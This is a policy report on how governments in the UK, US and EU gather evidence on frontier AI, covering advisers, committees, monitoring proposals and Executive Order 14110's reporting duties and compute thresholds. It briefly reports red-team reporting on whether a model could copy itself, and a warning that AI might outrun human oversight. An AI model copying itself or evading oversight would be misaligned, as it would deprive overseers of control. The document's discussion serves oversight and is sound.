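Outsiders can estimate some of what companies don't publish. Epoch AI estimated the computing used for Grok 4 partly from xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague. It puts the carbon dioxide from training the model at about 154,000 tons, while Stanford HAI puts it at about 73,000. Estimates that differ by a factor of two may be good enough for a general picture of the industry's growth, but not for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold.

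### Academic dependence on companies

Academics who study frontier models usually depend on the companies that make them. The most common form of release in 2025 was online access without the weights, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Researchers can test such a model's answers, but the company sets the price and terms. It can also change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

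Even with public programmes, researchers still depend on companies. More than 25 private partners, including large technology companies, took part in the NAIRR pilot, according to NSF. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the project. The MIT project behind the Brookings article about industry's influence receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, as well as from NSF.

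Company support does not show that the results are wrong. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the Alignment Project's proposals, and public money alone would have funded less of its work. Company support is more likely to affect what researchers choose to study. A group that needs a company's model next year has a reason to avoid questions that might embarrass the company, and a funding agency will never see the proposals the group decides not to write. Nobody has good data on how often this happens.

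### Would more public money restore the government's view?

In their Brookings article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson call for public computing, funds to keep good researchers in universities, and easier immigration for AI specialists. They describe the $2.6 billion over six years then under discussion for NAIRR as modest compared with industry spending. It would have averaged about $430 million a year, less than the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run.

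The best reason for governments to fund AI research is that it trains people. A government cannot judge a company's claims without staff who have done similar work, and most of them will have studied at a university. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but most ministries cannot recruit like that. Few new AI PhDs go into government, so even a modest number of extra graduates willing to work there would help.

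Public money also pays for methods that do not depend on a company's own account. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems made more mistakes with women and with darker-skinned people. Their study required well-chosen photographs and access to the products, but not much computing power. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which has NSF money for this work, publishes its fully open Olmo models with their training data and code. Olmo 3.1 Think came out about five months after Grok 4 and performed comparably on several benchmarks with roughly a ninetieth of the parameters. Researchers can use it to study how training data affect behaviour, which they cannot do with Grok 4.

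Following the frontier may also cost less than leading it. If most of a company's computing goes on finding out what works, a public laboratory that already knew what works could skip the failed experiments. But it would have to learn this from somewhere, and companies publish less of it than they used to. The laboratory would also still be behind. A public model that matched last year's best would be valuable for science, but a minister would learn little from it about what companies have now.

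More grants would therefore improve a government's understanding of AI in general much more than its knowledge of the newest models. That general understanding is still worth paying for, because officials who do not understand the technology cannot make much use of a confidential briefing. Funding also has to be steady, since researchers take years to train. AISI planned to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

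Researchers do not have enough access to the newest models. The Brookings proposals would address this by giving academics and other independent experts the access they need to audit the most important company systems. A research grant can pay for the use of a released model, but not for access to one the company has not released.

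## Chief scientists, advisory bodies and advisers to parliaments, 2016–2026

Ministers and legislators seldom read research papers or test results themselves. They rely on advisers to select the material, explain it and say how far to trust it. Some of these advisers are civil servants, and others sit part-time on councils and commissions. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them.

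### Chief scientific advisers

The UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and Cabinet and is responsible for the quality of scientific evidence across government, according to the official announcement *Professor Dame Angela McLean takes up role of Government Chief Scientific Adviser*. Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist and former chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, has held the post since 2023. She leads the Government Office for Science, which is formally part of the business and science department but works independently of it. In an emergency the office assembles a group of scientists to advise the government's crisis committee, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

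McLean can draw on departmental chief scientists and a profession of about 10,000 government scientists and engineers (McLean, 2026, *Bring science and engineering in early*). She also co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, a group of outside experts who advise the prime minister on questions that concern several departments. She can ask departments for their evidence and see secret material, but she has no legal power to make an AI company hand over test results. Before the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, her office published an assessment of the future risks of frontier AI, with five scenarios for 2030. The assessment relied mainly on published research and conversations with experts.

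The nearest American equivalent is the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976. The director advises the president, coordinates research across federal agencies and helps set their research budgets. The Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios in the post in March 2025. He had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. His office can get information from agencies, but it has to ask companies for theirs, often through a public request for comments. One such request in early 2025, on AI policy, drew more than 10,000 responses in about five weeks. The office can quickly learn what companies want from the government this way, but it learns little about what their models can do.

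In October 2016, after a series of public workshops, the White House science office published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. *Preparing for the Future* agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, with abilities across the full range of human tasks, was at least decades away. To provide warning if this changed, it recommended that an interagency committee watch for milestones and report them to senior officials, and that companies keep the government informed of their progress, including milestones they expected to reach soon. Companies were not obliged to do so. A new president took office in January 2017, and the science office then had no confirmed director until January 2019.

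### Advisers who deal only with AI

Because a chief scientist has to cover everything from pandemics to nuclear fusion, British prime ministers have also had an adviser who deals only with AI. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, took the job in 2025 after the investor Matt Clifford left it. She was also AISI's chief technology officer, a combination that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives as one reason for AISI's influence across government. She could take AISI's results on unreleased models straight to the prime minister without waiting for a written report, but she could not give an independent opinion of AISI's work. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had much weaker links to decision-makers. It tested Anthropic's newest models in 2026, but according to Transformer, its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the White House's decision to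 restrict them.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised a new adviser "in due course". Three weeks later Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, was still looking for one, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cited *The Guardian*. The new adviser would cover frontier AI, public services and the effect of AI on graduate jobs.

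Burnham had other sources of advice in the meantime. Patrick Vallance, McLean's predecessor as chief scientist, chairs the AI Taskforce, and Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, runs it (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). AISI's directors can also write to the prime minister directly, as they did on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed how uncertain this was. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees.

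This was about as fast as official advice can travel, but Burnham had been in office for four months, and AISI had been publishing evidence of rapid progress throughout. The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue to him when he took office. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to change that. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told the committee others had to persuade him to give the AI minister a place in the Cabinet. Much of the delay in this case came from a busy prime minister's priorities, which faster testing would not have changed.

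In late 2024 the European Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office, which it had set up that year. The adviser's job is to make sure the office's model evaluations are scientifically sound. Because the office enforces the EU's AI Act, the adviser can use documents that the law requires companies to provide. The British and American advisers have to rely on goodwill or on another agency's agreements.

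### Commissions and councils

Governments that want more than one expert's opinion can appoint a group. The five bodies in the table had different tasks, but none could order a company to disclose anything.

| Body | Members | Access to secret or company information | Time to report | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | 15, from technology companies, universities and defence | Classified government information | Two years from first meeting to final report, with interim proposals | Many provisions in US defence laws |
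| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018–2020 | 52, from companies, universities and civil society | What members already knew | Ten months to ethics guidelines | Seven principles cited in the AI Act |
| UK AI Council, 2019–2023 | About 20, from companies, universities and public bodies | What members already knew | 20 months to its "roadmap" | Proposals for the 2021 national AI strategy |
| US National AI Advisory Committee, from 2022 | 27 at the start, including company, university and trade union staff | Mainly public information | One year to first report | Proposals on AI leadership in agencies |
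| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, since 2025 | Up to 24; the first 13 came almost entirely from technology companies and investment firms | Information from federal agencies on request | No fixed timetable | Direct advice to the president |

The National Security Commission on AI had the best access. Congress created it in August 2018, and members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The commissioners could see classified information, had a full-time staff and wrote classified material to accompany the public report. Several also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle and knew commercial AI first-hand. But they could choose what to share with the other commissioners, and their employers did not have to provide more.

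At first the commission held most of its meetings in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer freedom of information requests, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public. Open meetings let outsiders see whom a commission listens to, but they also make company staff less likely to say anything confidential.

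The EU's expert group had far more members and no secrets to discuss, and its main disputes were about values. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that industry had too much weight and that "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, had become mere "critical concerns" in the final text. The group's other recommendations that year did include limits on social scoring and mass surveillance, and five years later the AI Act banned several practices, including some kinds of scoring. The group mainly gave lawmakers a vocabulary, but it did not give them measurements of what AI could do.

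The UK AI Council closed in 2023, the year the government set up the taskforce that became AISI. The council's January 2021 roadmap went out of date slowly because it was mostly about skills, research, data and public trust. By 2023 ministers wanted results from testing models, which a council of busy people who met a few times a year could not provide.

The current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is closer to the industry than the other advisory bodies. Kratsios chairs it with David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI. The first members, named in March 2026, included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. These members know about unreleased models, chip supplies and spending plans months before the public does. They also have more money at stake in AI policy than almost anyone else, and officials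 cannot easily tell what they leave out of their advice.

### A recommendation that took six years

The American commission often gets credit for turning advice into law. For example, in early 2020, before its final report, it recommended what became NAIRR, the shared computing service for American researchers. It sent Congress proposals every few months, some with draft legal text, so that committees could put them straight into the annual defence bill.

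In January 2021 Congress passed a law that required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force on the idea. The task force started work that June and reported in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It proposed spending $2.6 billion, mostly on computers and data, with about $55–65 million a year for an organisation to run the service. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 and chose a permanent operator in September 2026, six and a half years after the commission's proposal. The operator's award is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force had proposed for that job.

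The commission was not solely responsible. Researchers at Stanford University had been campaigning for a national research cloud, and universities lobbied Congress for one. Still, the example suggests how much even well-connected advisers can achieve. The commission's method worked very well for getting a law through Congress, which took less than a year. The delays came later, with the task force, the funding and the contract.

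The commission also had a possible conflict of interest. Some critics argued that a national research cloud could pass public money to the cloud companies whose executives sat on the commission. University researchers badly needed the computing, so this did not make the recommendation a bad one. But officials who received it had reason to ask whether a commission without cloud executives would have proposed something else, such as a publicly owned supercomputer.

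### Expertise and independence

People's knowledge of frontier models quickly goes out of date after they leave the companies that make them. A government can therefore hire an adviser with current knowledge and ties to a company, or an independent one who has to learn about the newest models from someone else. If it rejects everyone with industry ties, it loses the advisers whose knowledge is most current. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because it was hostile to the company.

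Matt Clifford's career shows how hard it is to keep the roles apart. When he appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023, he had just been one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. He was also chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, and chair of ARIA, the public research agency. He then wrote the government's AI plan, published in January 2025, and was the prime minister's AI adviser for part of that year. In early September 2026 Anthropic hired him to manage its work with governments outside North America, as The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported, and he planned to stay at ARIA.

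Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she asked how the government had assessed the conflict of interest before agreeing to it, and what would stop Clifford from sharing, intentionally or not, commercially valuable information he had obtained through ARIA. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, in which a person steps back from particular decisions.

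According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, a spokesperson said that "robust mitigations" had been agreed with the department and that Clifford would take no part in business that might involve a conflict of interest. ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic, among other AI suppliers. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives had handled the licence discussions and that Clifford had neither taken part in them nor seen them.

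These arrangements dealt better with ARIA's decisions about Anthropic than with the information its chair held. A chair can leave the room when the board discusses a contract with Anthropic, but he may also know which research ideas the agency considers promising or what rival companies have told it, and he still has that knowledge in his other job. However, there is no evidence that Clifford passed on anything he should not have, and a company that understands how governments think may also explain its technology to them better.

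Clifford resigned on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government started looking for a successor. The day he resigned, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moving between senior public posts and technology companies. He wanted an answer in four days, and Onwurah had asked for hers by 18 September. Onwurah's committee does not appear to have published a reply.

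Anthropic also hired other well-connected people in Britain besides Clifford. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, became a senior adviser to the company in 2025, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs its policy work in Europe. The committee that then reviewed former ministers' jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that Anthropic had signed an agreement with the government in February 2025 on uses of AI. Such hires are legal, and former ministers face limits on lobbying, but the hires help a company learn about the government at least as much as they inform the government about AI.

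A government can reduce the problem while still consulting people from companies. It can publish advisers' financial interests, impose a waiting period before they take industry jobs, and ask people from rival companies the same question. It can also employ its own experts to check the answers, as Britain does with AISI. This last safeguard is the most useful, although many of AISI's staff come from the same few companies and may return to them.

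### Research services and fellowships for legislators

Legislators usually have less technical help than ministers, and they need it partly to check what ministers tell them. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but kept the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts answer members' questions in confidence and write reports that do not recommend a policy. The service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is typical. In a few pages it explains an executive order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity and lists who must do what by when. It points out that the order never defined the "covered frontier models" it was about, and that the government might miss important models because companies could decline to take part. The report was published on 9 July, a week after the deadlines for five of the tasks had passed. It was good preparation for a hearing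 but contained no information about the models themselves.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. The GAO has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, but that right seldom extends to private companies that are not spending federal money. When it assessed the environmental effects of generative AI in April 2025, it could give only rough answers because developers disclosed too little about their energy and water use.

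Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has served both Houses since 1989. Its best-known publications are briefings of about four pages, which take several months to produce because staff interview experts and send drafts to outside reviewers. This pace suits explanations of how machine learning works better than accounts of what the newest models can do. The House of Commons Library is faster. It published *AI safety* by Rough (2026) on 12 October, the day before a committee hearing on the subject.

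Legislators can also bring in scientists and technologists on temporary placements. The Parliamentary Office takes doctoral students for about three months, and one of its fellows was on the staff for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). In Washington, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress, which specialises in computing, has placed technologists there since 2016. A fellow can read a company's technical report and tell a senator the same day whether it supports the claims in the press release.

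In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in Congress with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to people at Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would push Congress to focus on catastrophic risks and adopt rules that suited large companies. Horizon replied that its funders did not choose the fellows' placements or direct their work. Without the fellowships, many offices would have had nobody with technical training and would probably have relied more on lobbyists.

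### Hearings and lobbying

More than 450 organisations lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. Lobbyists can be a useful source because they answer quickly, know their employer's products and usually avoid outright lies for fear of losing access, but they have no obligation to mention bad results.

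British members of parliament also have less formal contact with outside speakers through all-party groups, which they can join on subjects that interest them. According to APPG AI's *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), the group on AI heard in March 2025 from people at AstraZeneca, Airbus Protect and the technology company Uptitude, as well as a BBC editor. They could speak about how businesses use AI, but their companies did not train frontier models.

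Hearings put legislators in direct contact with people who work on such models. Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, arranged nine closed forums between September and December 2023, in which senators heard from more than 150 people. The first included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia alongside union and civil rights leaders. Meeting in private may have made the guests franker, but it also kept outside experts from correcting mistakes. Outside experts can correct what is said at a public hearing, but witnesses may be less frank there, and each gets little time.

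Letters are slower, but committees can use them to ask for detail. Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models on 25 June 2026 and received a reply three weeks later. The reply became public only on 2 September, as the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026). MPs on other committees who relied on the published version got an answer that was nearly seven weeks old.

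### The committee that could not get a meeting

AISI knows more than any other British public body about what frontier models can do. When the government renamed it in 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed of its work. But its staff are civil servants, who appear before committees on behalf of ministers, and Parliament has no standing right to see AISI's results.

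In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It had questioned three ministers and also wanted to speak to AISI. Byrne complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, the same day he wrote about Clifford. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that AISI had not confirmed the committee's request for almost two months. AISI had just proposed a date, but it fell during the party conference recess, when members would be away. He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy of the letter to Narayan.

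On 23 September Narayan (2026) welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on AI security and looked forward to meeting it in October. The hearing took place on 13 October, about three months after the original request. By then the committee had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and had opened a new inquiry into AI safety, so AISI gave evidence to a different inquiry from the one for which Byrne had first wanted the meeting.

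The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels an hour apart. The first had researchers, including former OpenAI employees. The second had policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which left about 15 minutes per company. De Zoete appeared last, with two senior officials. This order let members put the researchers' warnings to the companies immediately, then ask AISI about both.

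Members heard some facts about unreleased models. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told them that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model refused too few requests and its alignment had not improved enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. It may well be, but the committee had only his description of the test results. Senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

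The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) five weeks after the hearing, much faster than a typical inquiry. Members praised AISI's work but pointed out that it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, which guaranteed neither access to models before release nor notice of incidents. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they wanted AISI to keep providing technical evidence and a separate regulator to have legal powers over companies. The committee asked the government to introduce the necessary bill in the next parliamentary session.

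## Proposals to measure AI directly, and the first compulsory reports, 2021–January 2025

In 2026 MPs complained that the British government relied on companies' goodwill for its evidence on AI, a problem that was by then several years old. From 2021 researchers proposed ways for governments to collect the evidence themselves, at first from public sources and later from the companies. In October 2023 the US government ordered developers to report on their largest models, but it revoked the order less than 15 months later.

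### A proposal for regular measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of data about it. Companies such as Clearview AI were selling facial recognition, and people were making deepfake videos, before governments had decided how to respond. Officials usually reacted by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. Yet researchers had been developing these technologies for well over a decade, so a government that followed the field could have prepared. Whittlestone and Clark wanted data more like economic statistics, such as the inflation figures governments use to manage the economy.

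They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to see what changes. Governments would do both for several aspects of AI:

- Harm from systems already in use. After the 2018 study of face-recognition products by Buolamwini and Gebru, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred such systems. It also found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, because companies keep updating their products.
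- Progress in research. Counts of papers show which subfields are attracting attention, and scores on standard tests show which are advancing. The data, money and computing power that go into a type of model can sometimes give an earlier warning.
- Capabilities that matter to a particular department. A health ministry might track AI for medical diagnosis, and a security agency might track programs that attack or defend software. If attack was improving faster, the government could spend more on defence.
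- Deployment. Officials would track how widely businesses use AI, in which industries and for which jobs.

Government staff would choose the questions and keep the central datasets, and universities or companies could do some of the specialised work. Doing the core work in-house would keep it relevant to policy and build technical expertise within the civil service.

Whittlestone and Clark advised governments to start with small pilot projects, each for officials with a specific policy question. They suggested eight, including a contest to find weaknesses in widely used image-recognition systems and a national record of harm from AI. The others would compare countries' research, examine whom AI datasets leave out, improve tests in commercially important fields, track which jobs AI is doing, track how fast each industry adopts it, and identify who controls the talent, data and computing power.

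The main risk they admitted was that a government would set up a measurement body with weak links to decision-makers, which is roughly the problem CAISI had in 2026 with its tests of Anthropic's models. They predicted that if governments did nothing, AI products would keep surprising lawmakers, who would respond with hurried legislation, and companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own interests.

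According to a footnote in the proposal, governments would test commercially available products and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer has, although companies might share some information about security threats in confidence. This limit on access now looks like the proposal's biggest weakness. A monitoring body of this kind could not have tested GPT-4 until OpenAI released it in March 2023, about seven months after the company finished training it.

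Clark (2023) returned to the subject that January in a book chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development*, warning that most governments' understanding of AI was declining just as companies were starting to deploy it on a large scale. AI researchers already used shared tests to regulate themselves informally, but he observed that the standard tests were becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate. He wanted governments to build systems for monitoring AI publications and connect them to policymaking. AI publications soon became less useful too, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4 two months later gave few details.

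### Asking companies for what only they know

Later proposals therefore concentrated on information that companies had not published. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, listed five things a government could measure: the inputs to a system, basic facts about the model and its data, how the developer built and tested it, the system's direct results (including accidents), and side effects such as pollution.

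The institute also reviewed the trackers that private groups already ran. Epoch AI's database depended on what developers disclosed, so it missed unreleased models. The AI Incident Database relied on news and user reports and probably contained too many spectacular failures and too few small, common ones. A government could require standard disclosures from every developer and keep commercial secrets confidential. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested legal duties for higher-risk systems if companies would not volunteer the information. In the meantime, it wanted the British government to ask leading companies to report when they began large training runs.

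In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone set out how such notices might work. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, published the plan on its website in the same week in 2023 that three companies promised the British government early access to their models. In a voluntary pilot, companies would send a "training run report" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence before and during training, and before and after release. Those due before training and before release would ideally arrive at least a month ahead. The reports would describe the company's tests and their results, the training compute, and the number, type and location of the chips. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot.

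Mulani and Whittlestone gave good reasons for wanting reports as well as access to models. A company might have run tests that the government lacked the skill to run, and nobody can find out how much compute went into training a model by using the model. Reports could also arrive before there was a finished model to test.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed sharing some of this information more widely.

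| Information | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, compute, data, expected uses | Governments |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents, near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, cases in which procedures failed | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

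A developer would receive other developers' safety information only if it contributed its own. To discourage companies from joining and then holding back, each could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. Kolt and two of his co-authors were working at Google DeepMind, which would have both contributed and received information. The scheme protected companies' commercial secrets from one another, but these were hard to separate from safety information. For example, a method for making a model behave well may be both a safeguard that rivals should know about and part of what makes the product good.

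Under both plans, a company might have decided not to run a test because it would have to hand over bad results. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and Kolt and colleagues suggested legal protection for companies that report. A government could also specify which tests companies must run, if it had staff who could keep the list up to date.

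### What if the developers do not know either?

In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) argued that regulators usually know less than the companies they oversee, but that AI developers are themselves still learning what their systems can do. She cited the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. In her view, the EU's AI Act and the US executive order wrongly assumed that developers had a clear idea of the risks and could plan for them. She thought regulators would need practical judgement and knowledge of business as well as technical skill.

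Kolt and colleagues saw the same unpredictability as a reason for more reporting. If one company discovers by chance that its model has a dangerous ability, others can immediately test for it. A government that sees several companies' results may also notice a pattern that no single company can see. This works best if companies share test results and near misses, since a company's overall verdict on its own model may be wrong. But Howell is right that reports cannot include the results of tests nobody has thought of, and officials would be unwise to treat a report that shows no dangers as proof of safety.

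### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report:

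- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST issued its planned guidance on red-team tests, companies had to include in their reports any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

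Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already used the act to survey other industries. It was a temporary basis for a permanent monitoring system. In July 2024 Thea D. Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for the reporting rule, told a Senate committee that the department's authority for industry studies would expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2024).

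The bureau argued that military suppliers would need advanced AI, so the government had to know who could make it and whether it was safe and reliable. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for less regulation, called this an abuse of a Korean War-era law. The law's purpose easily covers asking how many companies can build a model, but less clearly covers asking whether the model could help a terrorist. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* quotes Kendler describing the aim as "developing a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". That aim matched what the government needed, but it went well beyond a survey of defence suppliers.

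### Which training runs crossed the threshold

The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations for most models. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous with much less computing. The order also covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second and met conditions on their location and internal network.

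A company can estimate a model's training compute from its hardware:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s is the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is the average share of that maximum each chip achieves, and t is the training time in seconds.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a useful example, although the order was no longer in force by then. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours gives n × t as about 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At full speed, the total would be 8.9 × 10^26. Chips do not run at full speed throughout training, but even at an average of 12% the run would have crossed 10^26. At a more realistic 40%, Grok 4 used about 3.5 times the threshold, so xAI would have had to report it.

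Olmo 3.1 Think, a far smaller open model, would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024). Compute is a poor measure of danger, especially as developers learn to get more out of each operation. It is more useful for deciding which companies to question first, because they know how much they will use before training starts. The order also required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

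The cluster threshold made it harder for a large training run to surprise the government. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have known which companies could complete such a run in about a month, even if they had not announced one.

### The proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to turn the order into a regular reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). On the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies above the thresholds would notify the bureau of their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

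If a company planned training well in advance, the government could have heard about the model up to six months before work began. With short-notice projects, it might have heard only after training ended. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 29-day run immediately would have finished in mid-May but would not have had to notify the bureau until 15 July. Detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August, three months after the end of training. Such cases would probably have been rare, because companies have to arrange chips and money for runs of this size long beforehand.

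The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, this comes to about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. That would have been little work for companies that could afford such clusters, though the Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the requirements burdensome. A more serious weakness was that officials would have depended on written answers. The act allows the government to inspect records and premises, but the proposed rule did not set up any inspections or tests of the models.

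### What companies reported before the order ended

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. At an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a large amount of computing power and about their safety tests, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

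The bureau later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, so the order produced some compulsory reports. The public does not know which companies answered or what they said. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish such information. In July 2024 the journalist Aaron Holmes filed a freedom of information request for anything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic or other companies had submitted (*AI disclosures*, 2024). NIST replied, but the request does not appear to have made any company's report public.

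Companies may have had few finished models to report. In September 2024 the bureau said the threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Officials probably learned more from the survey about companies' plans, security and computing clusters than about the abilities of models above the threshold.

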